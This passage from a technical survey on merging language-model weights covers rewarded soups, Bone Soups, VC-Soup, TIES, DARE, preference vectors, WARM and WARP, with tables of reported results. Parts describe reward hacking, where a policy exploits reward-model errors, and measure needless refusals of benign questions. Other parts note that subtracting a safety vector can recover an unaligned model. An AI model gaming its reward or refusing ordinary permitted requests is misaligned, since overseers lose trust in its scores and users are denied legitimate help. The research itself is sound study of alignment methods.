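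The table shows each expert's score on its own task before merging and its average score after equal averaging with one of the other experts.

| Task | Supervised experts | GRPO experts |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 61.9 → 52.0 | 64.6 → 62.1 |
| Code | 60.5 → 56.0 | 65.6 → 61.7 |
| Instruction following | 63.9 → 49.2 | 90.0 → 84.4 |
| Logic puzzles | 86.2 → 30.8 | 85.2 → 37.8 |
| Ranking | 52.8 → 51.6 | 55.7 → 54.4 |

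The GRPO experts mostly lost less, but their scores on logic puzzles still dropped severely. Adding 0.7 of each expert's change to the starting model, instead of half, raised the puzzle score to 60.7, so much of that drop seems to come from diluting what the expert learned. Direction matters as well as distance. If only distance mattered, changes eight times shorter would make the second-order loss about 70 times smaller, but the table shows a far more modest improvement. Moving a supervised expert towards another expert also harmed it, while a random move of the same length had little effect.

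Ren and colleagues also suggest why models might still merge well after long reinforcement learning. Once nearly all sampled answers are correct, their rewards hardly differ, so the advantages approach zero and the updates shrink. This argument suits tasks with a definite maximum reward. A reward model for helpfulness or humour may keep giving different scores to different answers, and the policy would then keep changing.

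*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) directly tests linear mode connectivity between a policy trained with GRPO and one trained with evolution strategies, which try out random changes to the parameters. Both were trained on a sequence of tasks, and accuracy at three points between them showed no significant barrier after any stage. Because both policies had learned the same tasks, the test is closer to the original experiments on image classifiers than to rewarded soups.

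Experts trained with reinforcement learning on different tasks can also merge well. In *To Mix or To Merge* (2026), merged experts performed about as well as one policy trained on all domains together. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains*, trained five experts on Qwen3 models for about 300 steps each, then added 0.6 times each expert's weight change to the starting model. The merged models' average scores were within 0.2 points of the separate experts' average. The weight changes for different domains were almost at right angles, and the most similar pair, mathematics and science, had a cosine similarity of 0.05 on the larger model.

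The average result hides a loss in instruction following, where the merged models kept only about 60 per cent of the expert's gain on one benchmark. Mathematics, science and code improved one another, but instruction following got little help from the other experts. The merging coefficients add up to three, so this was not an average as in rewarded soups, where they sum to one and five equal coefficients would have kept only a fifth of each expert's weight change. The domains also have mostly separate prompts, whereas helpfulness and harmlessness can require opposite responses to the same prompt.

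## Merging policies whose attributes conflict

Plain averaging tends to do worst when the attributes conflict, so researchers have tried changing the experts' rewards, their training data, the parameter changes being merged, and the search for coefficients.

### Experts trained on mixed rewards

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, train each expert on a mixture of all the rewards, skewed towards one of them. The main reward gets a share β, and the others split the rest equally. With two attributes and β = 0.6, the experts' rewards are

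h₁ = 0.6r₁ + 0.4r₂,

h₂ = 0.4r₁ + 0.6r₂.

The mixing coefficients can then no longer equal the preference weights. If a user wants the first attribute to count for 80 per cent, an 80/20 mixture of these experts represents a weight of only 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56. Xie and colleagues therefore look for coefficients λ at which the experts' reward mixtures add up to the preference weights μ. If B is the matrix whose columns are the experts' reward weights, then Bλ = μ, and so λ = B⁻¹μ. For β = 0.6 this gives

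λ₁ = 3μ₁ − 2μ₂,

λ₂ = −2μ₁ + 3μ₂.

For μ = (0.8, 0.2), the coefficients are 2 and −1, which give 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.4 = 0.8. The negative coefficient puts the merged model beyond the first expert, on the side away from the second. Every preference weight above 0.6 needs this kind of extrapolation.

The method works well if the best parameters move in a nearly straight line as the preference weights change. Xie and colleagues illustrate it with a model that has two parameters and the rewards

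r₁ = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)²,

r₂ = −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)².

For equal weights, the best point is (2, −0.6). Averaging the two single-reward experts gives (2, 0), while averaging the experts trained with β = 0.6 gives about (2, −0.58). The table extends the example to other preference weights and a stronger skew, and shows how far the weighted reward falls short of the best possible value.

| Preference weights | Rewarded soups | Bone Soups, β = 0.8 | Bone Soups, β = 0.6 |
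|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.06 | below 0.01 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.58 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 1 and 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.87 |

Merging experts trained on similar rewards gives excellent compromises, but reaching the extremes requires extrapolating a long way. In this example, which users get the better model depends on β.

The language-model experiments used Llama-2-7B for assistant conversations and Reddit summaries, and T5-large for answering questions from supplied passages. The table gives hypervolumes.

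| Attribute pair | Rewarded soups | Bone Soups |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | 1.06 | 1.24 |
| Helpfulness and humour | 1.12 | 1.24 |
| Faithfulness and overall quality of summaries | 0.61 | 1.12 |
| Factuality and relevance | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Completeness and relevance | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Factuality and completeness | 0.17 | 0.20 |

On summaries, Rewards-in-Context had a higher hypervolume, 1.23, but only 6 of its 11 settings were on its front.

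To choose β, Xie and colleagues ran a fifth of the training with 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 and kept the value with the highest hypervolume, which was 0.6 for all three question-answering pairs. After full training, each of the three values was best on one pair. The hypervolume for 0.6 was at most 0.03 below the best, while the worst choice, 0.8 for completeness and relevance, was 0.06 below. Every value still beat rewarded soups. When they skipped the matrix step and copied the preference weights, the results fell below those of Bone Soups on all three pairs, and below those of rewarded soups on the factuality and completeness pair.

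The extrapolated models did better at the extremes than the two-parameter example would suggest. On question answering, they outscored the single-reward experts even on those experts' own attributes. Xie and colleagues attribute this to steadier training. With factuality as the only reward, the policy drifted from its starting point so quickly that training had to stop early, whereas the mixed reward produced higher factuality even though it gave factuality less weight. Some of the gain may come from avoiding a failure of PPO. The researchers also moved each merged model 10 to 50 per cent further from the starting model, which improved the front for helpfulness and harmlessness, so the mixed rewards may not explain the whole lead there.

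In Bone Soups, every expert's reward includes every attribute, so a developer who follows the method has to retrain all the experts to add an attribute. Rewarded soups does not require this retraining.

### Training on pairs where the attributes agree

VC-Soup, the method from Xu and colleagues mentioned in the previous section, keeps one expert per attribute but removes conflicting examples from the training data. For each preference pair, a reward model for every attribute scores both responses. The method standardises the scores and subtracts the rejected response's score from the chosen one's, which gives a gap Δᵢ for each attribute. The consistency of the pair is the cosine of the angle between these gaps and a vector of ones:

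VC = (Δ₁ + … + Δₙ) / (√n × √(Δ₁² + … + Δₙ²)).

Gaps of 1 and 0.5 give a consistency of 0.95, and gaps of 1 and −0.5 give 0.32. In the wasp-nest example, answer A scored 0.5 higher on helpfulness and 0.5 lower on harmlessness than the other answer. If those scores were already standardised, the pair's consistency would be 0.

The developer keeps only the pairs above a threshold in each expert's dataset, then trains the expert on them with DPO. With two attributes, a threshold of about 0.71 keeps only pairs in which the chosen response is at least as good on both. A threshold of 0 keeps pairs in which the gains outweigh the losses, and −0.71 excludes little more than pairs in which the chosen response is worse on both. These values change with more attributes. With three, the threshold must be at least about 0.82 to guarantee that the chosen response is at least as good on every attribute.

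Xu and colleagues trained LoRA adapters for LLaMA2-7B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and separated the effects of filtering and merging:

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | −0.27 | −0.52 |
| Helpfulness expert, all data | 2.37 | −2.56 |
| Harmlessness expert, all data | −1.62 | 1.12 |
| Merged experts, all data | 1.62 | −0.01 |
| Helpfulness expert, filtered data | 2.10 | 0.12 |
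| Harmlessness expert, filtered data | 1.25 | 0.71 |
| Merged experts, filtered data (VC-Soup) | 2.20 | 0.57 |

The filtered helpfulness expert beats the merged unfiltered experts on both attributes, so most of the improvement comes from the data. Merging then adds 0.45 points of harmlessness and a little helpfulness. In a test with honesty as a third attribute, VC-Soup scored 2.62 for helpfulness, 0.11 for harmlessness and 4.44 for honesty, compared with 1.28, −1.38 and 0.68 for plain averaging. A single model trained on a weighted sum of DPO losses scored higher on harmlessness, at 0.46, but lower on the other two attributes. GPT-4, as a judge, also preferred VC-Soup's responses to every baseline's.

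Filtering narrows the range of control. The unfiltered experts differ by four points on helpfulness, and the filtered ones by less than one. No mixture of the filtered experts is likely to match the harmlessness of the unfiltered specialist. Xu and colleagues likewise found that stricter thresholds produced better but shorter Pareto fronts. The filter also removes the examples that show what to do when attributes conflict. A model can learn from the remaining examples that a good answer is both useful and safe, but it sees few cases where it must give up one for the other.

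### Task arithmetic, TIES and DARE

Other methods leave training alone and change what goes into the merge. They work with task vectors, τᵢ = θᵢ − θ₀, which are the changes that fine-tuning made to the starting model θ₀. Task arithmetic, which Ilharco and colleagues introduced in 2022, scales these vectors and adds them:

θ = θ₀ + λ₁τ₁ + … + λₙτₙ.

If the coefficients sum to one, this is weight averaging. They don't have to, and a negative coefficient removes a behaviour instead of adding it. But Song and Zheng report that strong subtraction to reduce bias often makes the model less fluent and worse at its tasks.

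Two well-known refinements try to stop task vectors from cancelling each other:

- **TIES** sets the smallest changes in each task vector to zero. For each parameter, it then finds the sign with the larger total change and averages only the changes with that sign. If the helpfulness expert raised a parameter by 0.30 and the harmlessness expert lowered it by 0.10, plain averaging gives +0.10 and TIES gives +0.30.
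- **DARE** deletes a random share p of the changes and divides the remaining ones by 1 − p. With p = 0.9, one change in ten survives at ten times its size. The expected total stays the same, but fewer parameters receive changes from more than one expert. Developers can then apply TIES to the result.

Neither method accounts for what a parameter does. In the TIES example, the harmlessness expert loses all influence on that parameter, even if its small change mattered more to safety than the large change did to helpfulness.

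### Subtracting the reversed preference

A task vector contains everything an expert learned, including habits that have nothing to do with the attribute. Liang, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, try to isolate the attribute by training a second expert on the same data with the labels reversed. For helpfulness, one model learns to prefer the more helpful response in each pair and another learns to prefer the less helpful one. The preference vector is the difference between them:

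φ_helpful = θ_helpful+ − θ_helpful−.

The developer builds a harmlessness vector in the same way and adds both to the starting model:

θ = θ₀ + η₁φ_helpful + η₂φ_harmless.

The subtraction cancels whatever both models learned from the data, such as its usual format. Two attributes require four DPO runs, and each additional attribute requires two more. The coefficients η₁ and η₂ default to 1, a value chosen by testing several on validation data.

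The table gives reward-model scores on the PKU-SafeRLHF attributes. Rewarded soups here merges two policies trained with PPO.

| Starting model | Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Rewarded soups | 0.46 | 4.76 |
| | Preference vectors | 1.39 | 3.59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Rewarded soups | 1.81 | 5.57 |
| | Preference vectors | 2.00 | 3.25 |
| Mistral-7B | Rewarded soups | −1.81 | 2.90 |
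| | Preference vectors | 1.34 | 2.47 |

Preference vectors are more helpful than rewarded soups on all three models but less harmless, so neither method dominates. Human judges who ranked responses from four methods found the same pattern. Preference vectors won 77.5 per cent of comparisons on helpfulness and 52.2 per cent on harmlessness, while rewarded soups won 38.4 and 58.6 per cent.

Part of the difference in harmlessness may come from needless refusals. On the 8B Llama model, rewarded soups refused 18.9 per cent of benign factual questions and preference vectors refused 10.1 per cent. The training algorithm seems to matter a great deal. When Liang and colleagues built preference vectors from experts trained with PPO instead of DPO, the model scored 2.47 for helpfulness and 5.93 for harmlessness, better than rewarded soups on both, but refused 69.8 per cent of the benign questions. The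 harmlessness score evidently barely penalises such refusals. DPO also explains most of the reduction in training time, from 31 hours to 4 on eight H100 GPUs.

Liang and colleagues tested whether the reversed experts were necessary by adding only the two ordinary task vectors. On the 8B model, helpfulness fell from 2.00 to 1.45 and harmlessness from 3.25 to 1.27. However, removing the reversed experts changes the size of the step as well as its direction. The ordinary and reversed task vectors for helpfulness point in largely opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.71. If they are equally long, their difference is about 1.85 times as long as either. Some of the gain from the reversed experts may therefore come from taking a longer step in much the same direction, which a developer could do without training them.

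The researchers also added vectors for honesty and for supportive, counselling-style replies to the 3B model. With all four vectors, every attribute scored above the starting model, but helpfulness was lower than with only the original two (1.01, down from 1.39), as was harmlessness (2.67, down from 3.59). Adding only the counselling vector to the original two lowered honesty from −1.17 to −1.86. Existing vectors don't need retraining when another is added, but the effect of each depends on which others are present.

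### Searching for the coefficients

The methods above mostly set a few coefficients by rule or by trying several values. With a separate coefficient for each group of layers, a merge can reach trade-offs that a single coefficient misses, as in the two-parameter example of the previous section, but there are soon too many combinations to try. Agarwal, Bonagiri and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Model Merging*, propose a guided search called MOBO-Merge:

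1. Build and test merged models with a few initial sets of coefficients.
2. For each objective, fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the score of untried coefficients and how uncertain each prediction is.
3. Choose the coefficients with the largest expected increase in hypervolume.
4. Build and test that merged model, add its scores to the data, and return to step 2.

A set of coefficients can be promising because the statistical model predicts a high score for it or because that prediction is very uncertain. The search therefore both improves known trade-offs and explores new ones.

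Agarwal and colleagues merged experts in instruction following, mathematics and code, based on Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used 30 per cent of each benchmark for the search and the remaining 70 per cent to test the models on the resulting fronts. Guided search had a higher average hypervolume over ten runs than random search in 11 of 12 settings. The table gives the results for Llama. Hypervolumes are comparable only between merges of the same number of models.

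| Models merged | Merging method | Guided search | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Weight averaging | 0.1036 | 0.1017 |
| | TIES | 0.1145 | 0.0764 |
| | Averaging in four blocks of layers | 0.1057 | 0.0879 |
| Three | Weight averaging | 0.0430 | 0.0367 |
| | TIES | 0.0429 | 0.0055 |
| | Averaging in four blocks of layers | 0.0634 | 0.0289 |

Guidance hardly helps with two models and one coefficient, since random values soon cover the whole range. The exception among the 12 settings was such a case, on Qwen, where guided search scored 0.0659 and random search scored 0.0664. The larger gains came with four to eight coefficients. Guided search also tested slightly more merged models, because it ran 100 guided steps in addition to its initial designs, while random search stopped at 100. Those extra tests can hardly explain a gap like the one for TIES with three models.

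The results are only indirect evidence about preference attributes because, unlike helpfulness and harmlessness, these skills mostly apply to separate prompts. The benchmarks also have answers that a program can check. If reward models supplied the scores instead, a search over many coefficients could find a merge that exploits their errors, as a policy can learn to do during training.

### Mixing data or merging models

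A developer with data for several attributes could also put all of it into one training run. Two studies compare this with merging. One, *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (2024), balances safety against general performance in several languages. SLERP, which interpolates between two models along an arc instead of a straight line, gave the best compromise. Compared with mixing the data, it reduced harm by 3.1 per cent and improved general performance by 7.0 per cent. TIES reduced harm most, by 10.4 per cent, and plain averaging improved general performance most, by 8.6 per cent. Merging also helped when each expert had learned both safety and general tasks in one language, so its benefits do not come only from training attributes separately.

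Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, found that whether it is better to mix data or merge models depends on the merging method. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct with DPO on ten preference datasets covering helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. For merging, they divided the data among five expert models by the attributes the labels measured. The conflicts differed between attributes. On Mistral, training for honesty lowered harmlessness by 5.2 per cent, and training for harmlessness lowered honesty by 5.1 per cent.

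The table shows the average relative gain over the starting model across the three attributes. The data mixture is the best of three the researchers tried, and it leaves out conflicting examples.

| Method | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Best data mixture | 10.2% | 1.5% |
| Weight averaging | 7.4% | 0.0% |
| Rewarded soups | 9.6% | −0.2% |
| Task arithmetic | 2.8% | 0.6% |
| TIES | 0.5% | 1.0% |
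| DARE | 6.2% | 0.6% |
| DARE with TIES | 5.1% | 1.6% |
| TSVM | 13.0% | 2.5% |
| RESM | 15.0% | 3.4% |

Plain averaging, rewarded soups, TIES alone and DARE alone did not beat the best data mixture on either model. The two methods that clearly did were TSVM and RESM. Both split each expert's parameter change in each layer into separate directions, keep the strongest, and make the directions from different experts perpendicular before adding them. RESM, Yang and colleagues' own method, also reduces the influence of changes that look like noise and keeps a different number of directions in each layer.

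More than three quarters of RESM's gain in average score on Llama comes from harmlessness, which combines a safety test with a test of whether the model answers harmless questions that sound risky. The score on the second test rose from 27.0 to 69.3, while the safety score fell from 91.2 to 89.9, so merging mainly reduced excessive refusals on this model. The best data mixture scored higher than RESM on both helpfulness and safety. On Mistral, RESM improved both parts of the harmlessness score, but honesty fell slightly.

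### One unsafe ingredient

A single unsafe model can also make the merged model unsafe, as Hammoud and colleagues reported in 2024. A task vector encodes both an expert's skills and its tendency to comply with dangerous requests, and a merging method that uses only the parameters cannot separate the two. Even an ordinary helpfulness expert from a trusted source can be unsafe. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, training on helpfulness alone lowered harmlessness from −0.52 to −2.56.

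If every ingredient has had safety training, the risk seems smaller. In *Is heterogeneous model soup tasty?*, Motyka, Walkowiak and colleagues (2025) merged versions of a 12-billion-parameter Polish model that had learned from the same preference data through three different algorithms. When they averaged two versions equally, safety was on average within one percentage point of the mean of the two ingredients. Other qualities suffered more, and proactivity fell by about 20 points in two of the three combinations. The evaluation had only 181 prompts, and none of the ingredients was unsafe, so the study does not contradict Hammoud and colleagues.

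Merging can also restore some safety. In *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues start with technical-domain expert models that have lost their safety training or never had any. They made such a model safer, while preserving its usefulness, by interpolating between its task vector and one from an aligned model. A more selective approach brings in layers from a safety-aligned model only where the expert's own layers depart from safe behaviour. Song and Zheng warn that cautious merging may leave safety problems in place, and that subtracting the safety vector can recover an unaligned model.

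Merging in a model that never learned to refuse can weaken safety, even if that model is otherwise harmless. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merges instruction-tuned models with their own base models. As the base model's share grew, scores on a test of toxic text fell to about the base model's level, while scores on a test of hazardous knowledge stayed nearly flat. The paper argues that such a merge is at least as safe as the base model, which anyone can already download. This argument holds for the merged model's knowledge but not necessarily for its behavior, because it may follow instructions much better than the base model and still refuse less often than the instruction-tuned one. Developers therefore need to test refusals and harmful compliance on the merged model itself, at each mixture they intend to offer.

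## Averaging reward models and checkpoints during training

Most merging methods described so far combine experts trained for different attributes. Developers also average models trained for the same goal, as in model soups, to make the result more reliable. Song and Zheng trace this practice to stochastic weight averaging, a 2018 method by Izmailov and colleagues that averages checkpoints from a single training run. The averaged model tends to lie in a flatter region of the loss and to work better on new data.

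### Reducing errors or setting a balance

Suppose M models learn from the same signal, and the output of each has an error with variance σ². If the errors of any two models have correlation ρ, and the models are close enough for averaging parameters to approximate averaging outputs, the error of the averaged model has variance

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/M].

With ρ = 0.5, averaging six models lowers the variance by about 42 per cent, and averaging more can lower it by at most half. Averaging does not reduce an error that all the models share. Because the models are all trained for the same goal, the mixing coefficients matter little and are usually equal.

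When merging a helpfulness model with a harmlessness model, someone has to choose the coefficients, because they set the balance between the two goals. Crisostomi also treats merging for a shared objective and merging across tasks as separate problems.

### WARM: averaging reward models

Reward hacking occurs when a policy learns to exploit the errors of its reward model and produces responses that score highly but that people dislike. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) names two causes. During training, the policy's responses drift away from those in the preference data, so the reward model has to score unfamiliar text. The preference labels are also inconsistent. Annotators for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, agreed only 72.6 per cent of the time.

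WARM, short for weight averaged reward models, has three steps:

1. Take a language model after supervised fine-tuning and add an output layer that returns a score. Train this layer alone first, so that all the reward models start with the same one.
2. Fine-tune M copies on the same preference pairs, in different orders and with slightly different training settings. The copies can also start from different checkpoints of the same supervised run.
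3. Average the parameters: φ_WARM = (φ₁ + … + φ_M)/M.

Like a merged policy, the averaged reward model takes no more compute to run than a single model. Ramé and colleagues also tried averaging checkpoints from one reward-model run, which needs less training but worked less well. The early checkpoints were inaccurate, and the later ones were too similar for averaging to help much.

### Why memorised noise shrinks

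Averaging parameters can suppress memorised errors more strongly than averaging scores. Ramé and colleagues explain this with a simplified two-layer model. The first layer selects features of a response, and the second gives each one a weight.

Suppose two reward models, each with two layers, have both learned to prefer faithful summaries, but only one has also learned a quirk that reproduces a wrong label. Averaging either their scores or their parameters preserves the full influence of faithfulness. Averaging the scores halves the quirk's influence, while averaging the parameters halves it in each layer, leaving a quarter.

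Let p be the probability that a training run learns a given feature. When a developer combines a large number of models, the feature's influence is proportional to p if the developer averages their scores, and to p² if the developer averages their parameters. A feature that 90 per cent of runs learn therefore has 9 times the influence of one that 10 per cent learn under score averaging, and 81 times under parameter averaging. Ramé and colleagues expect the exponent for parameter averaging to grow with the number of layers.

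To test the idea, they swapped 25 per cent of the training labels. The averaged reward model reproduced fewer of the wrong labels than the average of the scores did, and it was more accurate on summaries unlike those in the training data. It was slightly worse on the correctly labelled training pairs. The differences were modest, with the averaged model's results ranging from about 6 percentage points lower than those of the averaged scores to 2 points higher.

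This mechanism treats a useful feature that few runs learn the same way as noise. It also preserves faults that the models share. If every reward model favours long summaries, p = 1 and the averaged model favours them just as much, a limitation that Ramé and colleagues acknowledge. If labels conflict because annotators weigh helpfulness and harmlessness differently, averaging does not recover the separate attributes lost in the pooled labels.

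### The summarisation experiment

Ramé and colleagues tested WARM on summaries of Reddit posts. A large PaLM model supplied the preference labels, and much smaller PaLM models served as reward models and policies. The researchers trained ten reward models, ranked them by accuracy on 92,000 pairs of unfamiliar summaries, and averaged the weights of the best two, the best six, or all ten.

Averaging two reward models raised accuracy on the unfamiliar summaries by less than one percentage point. The effect on policies was much larger, probably because reinforcement learning pushes a policy toward responses that the reward model overrates. A larger reward model that was not used to train the policy scored the policy's responses as training went on. Its scores first rose and then collapsed, as one would expect from reward hacking. Averaging more reward models delayed the collapse.

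The policy trained with six weight-averaged reward models won 79.4 per cent of comparisons against a policy trained with the best single one. Averaging all ten delayed reward hacking further but did not improve the best result, perhaps because the last four were less accurate. Averaging the weights of two reward models (WARM) also beat averaging their scores. The researchers did not average the scores of more than two models because of the computation required.

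The same large PaLM model labelled the training data and judged these comparisons, so the 79.4 per cent shows that the averaged reward model led to summaries closer to PaLM's preferences. No people judged the summaries, although earlier work had found that this kind of automatic labelling agrees with human judgements about as well as people agree with each other.

### Averaging reward models for different attributes

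Ramé and colleagues suggest extending WARM to reward models trained on data from different groups of annotators, with unequal coefficients to produce personalised policies. The coefficients would set the balance between groups before the policy is trained, whereas rewarded soups sets the balance between rewards afterwards.

The two-layer model gives a reason for caution. Suppose a helpfulness model and a harmlessness model each rely on one feature of their own and share a third, fluency. The table shows the influence of each feature when both models count equally.

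| Feature | Scores averaged | Parameters averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Harmlessness | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Fluency | 1 | 1 |

Averaging the parameters halves the influence of both attributes relative to fluency. Averaging removes noise when the models share a goal, but here the same effect would weaken what distinguishes the attributes. Real reward models are much deeper and their features overlap, so the size of the loss in them is unknown. Still, a developer with separate reward models for several attributes has good reason to run them all and add their scores.

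### WARP: averaging policies at three points

*WARP* (Ramé, Ferret and colleagues, 2024), short for weight averaged rewarded policies, applies averaging to the policy. The trade-off is between the reward and the KL divergence from the supervised model, which is used to measure how much the policy has forgotten. WARP uses a different kind of average at each of three points.

**A moving reference.** The usual KL penalty ties the policy to a fixed starting model. WARP ties it to a moving average of its own past parameters, updated after every training step:

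θ_ema ← (1 − μ)θ_ema + μθ_policy.

The policy then maximises

r(x, y) − β log[π_θ(y | x) / π_ema(y | x)].

With μ = 0.01, the starting model still makes up 37 per cent of the reference after 100 steps, but less than 1 per cent after 500. The penalty is therefore stricter at first than later. It mainly limits how fast the policy changes, whereas a fixed reference limits how far the policy can move from where it started.

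**Spherical interpolation.** The developer trains two or more policies in this way from the same start, on the same reward but with the prompts in different orders. If δ₁ and δ₂ are their task vectors and Ω is the angle between them, the merged policy is

θ_slerp = θ_init + [sin((1 − λ)Ω)/sin Ω] δ₁ + [sin(λΩ)/sin Ω] δ₂.

WARP calculates this separately for each layer. The angles were close to 90 degrees, so for an equal mixture both multipliers are about 0.71, and spherical interpolation keeps the merged change as long as either policy's own change. Plain averaging would use multipliers of 0.5, making the merged change only 71 per cent as long.

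**Interpolation back towards the start.** The last step moves the merged policy part of the way back:

θ_η = (1 − η)θ_init + ηθ_slerp.

For small changes, the KL divergence grows with the square of the distance, while the reward grows roughly in proportion to it. At η = 0.3, the policy would then keep 30 per cent of the reward gain with 9 per cent of the divergence. Varying η gives a range of trade-offs without further training. The developer can also start another round of all three steps from the policy at η = 0.3.

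### What each step contributed

The experiments trained Gemma 7B, an open Google model, on conversation prompts. Without a KL penalty, the divergence reached 200 within about 1,000 steps, largely through reward hacking. With the fixed reference, the reward levelled off at about −0.62 for β = 0.1 and −0.46 for β = 0.01. The moving reference gave a better trade-off between reward and divergence, although the fixed one with β = 0.01 matched it at low divergence.

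Merging two policies by spherical interpolation gave a higher reward than either policy alone or their plain average, with slightly more divergence. In an equal mixture, both merging methods change each layer in the same direction, and only the size of the change differs. If the two policies' changes are at 90 degrees to each other in every layer, interpolating from the spherical merge back to the starting weights passes through the plain average at η ≈ 0.71. Spherical interpolation therefore mainly extends the range of available policies.

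One possible explanation for the higher reward is that the two task vectors share a small part and otherwise consist of changes specific to each run. Merging makes the shared part about 1.4 times as large while keeping the total length the same. If the reward comes from the shared part, the merged policy will score higher.

The weight changes of the experts for mathematics, science and other domains discussed earlier were almost perpendicular, but so are those of two WARP policies trained on the same reward. A right angle between two experts' weight changes is therefore weak evidence that their tasks need different changes to the model.

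Interpolating back towards the starting weights gave better trade-offs than any checkpoint from the individual training runs. These trade-offs improved further when Ramé and colleagues merged up to five policies, and again when they repeated the whole procedure, though with diminishing returns.

Since the reward model was reliable only near the supervised model, they also compared responses side by side with those of three other open models. A response scored 0.5, 1 or 1.5 points depending on how much better it was, and negative points if it was worse.

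| Policy | Against Mistral 7B v1 | Against Mistral 7B v2 | Against Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B 1.1, as released | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| One policy with a moving reference | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| WARP, one round | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| WARP, three rounds | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| WARP, five rounds | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

The first round produced more than half of the improvement over the single policy, and there was no improvement after the third. Training two policies in each of three rounds took 46,000 steps in total, about five times as many as the single policy, so some of the gain may come from the additional training. After three rounds, the model also scored 66.8 per cent on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, compared with 55.6 for the released Gemma 7B 1.1. The two models had different training histories, so this difference cannot be attributed to averaging alone.

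All these policies were trained on the same reward, so WARP's adjustable coefficient η controls how strongly the policy is optimized for that reward, not the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. Ramé and colleagues note that the merged policies can also be trained on different rewards, which would make the second step work much like rewarded soups.

### Averaging in released models

Google DeepMind has since used weight averaging in a released model family. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) presents open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, trained with distillation and a new post-training recipe. According to a Korean-language summary, *(논문 요약) Gemma 3 Technical Report (Paper)*, the recipe combines distillation from a larger model with reinforcement learning that uses a weight-averaged model. The rewards come from human feedback, the results of running code, and correct answers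 to mathematics problems. The summary does not specify how many models were averaged, how much averaging improved the results, or whether the models learned from the same signal, as in WARM, or from different ones.

Among the 2026 systems mentioned earlier, Instella-MoE and the company model in *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* merge parameters, while Kimi K3, Nemotron 3 Ultra and DeepSeek V4 use distillation. Distillation requires another training run, but the specialists' parameters don't need to be close together.

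## Adapters trained separately, routed or trained together

Developers can merge adapters much as they merge whole models. But a LoRA adapter stores its change to a layer as a product of two thin matrices, BA, so the developer has to choose between averaging the products and averaging the two factors separately.

### Averaging products or factors

With mixing coefficients λ₁ and λ₂, averaging the products of two adapters changes the layer by

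λ₁B₁A₁ + λ₂B₂A₂.

This is ordinary weight averaging. Averaging the factors gives something else:

(λ₁B₁ + λ₂B₂)(λ₁A₁ + λ₂A₂) = λ₁²B₁A₁ + λ₂²B₂A₂ + λ₁λ₂(B₁A₂ + B₂A₁).

In the smallest case, every matrix is a single number. If B₁ = A₁ = 1 and B₂ = A₂ = −1, both adapters add 1 to the layer, and so does the average of their products. Averaging the B's and the A's separately gives 0 for each, so the merged adapter adds nothing.

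The last bracket of the formula contains the cross terms. A picks out r features of the layer's input, and B turns them into changes in the output. The term B₁A₂ therefore applies the first adapter's output changes to the second adapter's features, a combination that neither adapter learned. The squared coefficients also weaken what each adapter learned, since in an equal mixture each adapter's own product has a weight of a quarter instead of a half.

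The sign change in the example is one case of a wider ambiguity. For any invertible r × r matrix M, the factors BM and M⁻¹A have the same product as B and A, so two training runs can reach similar updates through incompatible factors. Training the adapters from the same random seed reduces this problem, because LoRA training usually starts with a random A and with B at zero, so the adapters start with the same A. As long as A hardly changes during training, averaging the factors gives the correct result, (λ₁B₁ + λ₂B₂)A.

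Concatenation avoids cross terms altogether. The developer places the scaled B matrices side by side and stacks the A matrices, so that

[λ₁B₁ λ₂B₂] × [A₁ above A₂] = λ₁B₁A₁ + λ₂B₂A₂.

Two adapters of rank 64 become one of rank 128. If the coefficients stay fixed, the developer can add the product of the combined adapter's factors to the base model's weights, and generation needs no extra computation. AdapterHub's *Merging Adapters*, the documentation of a software library, also describes adding the adapters' products and then computing new factors by singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, each with a singular value that gives its size. Keeping only the r largest pieces restores the original rank, r, but discards the rest.

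*Preference-Aligned LoRA Merging* (Jeong, Lee and Yoon, 2026) compared the two kinds of averaging on six adapters for Llama-3 8B, each trained on a different dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Combining the products preserved 74.6 per cent of the separate adapters' accuracy on average, and combining the factors preserved 71.9 per cent. With eight adapters for image classification, the figures were 63.8 and 63.7 per cent. In both tests, most of the loss came from merging itself rather than from the cross terms.

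### Directions that a merge can lose

To study that loss, Jeong and colleagues split each adapter into its r rank-one directions, each the product of one column of B and one row of A. They measure how varied a set of directions is by its effective rank,

exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ),

where pₖ is the share of the k-th squared singular value in the total. Two equal singular values give an effective rank of 2. If one of them holds 99 per cent of the total, the effective rank is about 1.06.

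The combined effective rank of all the adapters' directions was about 70 per cent of the sum of their separate effective ranks, so the adapters overlapped little. When the researchers treated each adapter as a single finished update, the effective rank was much lower. They interpret the gap as a collapse of useful subspaces during merging. Part of the gap arises because eight adapters of rank 16 have 128 directions but only eight finished updates. A weighted sum of the eight still contains all 128 directions, but in fixed proportions.

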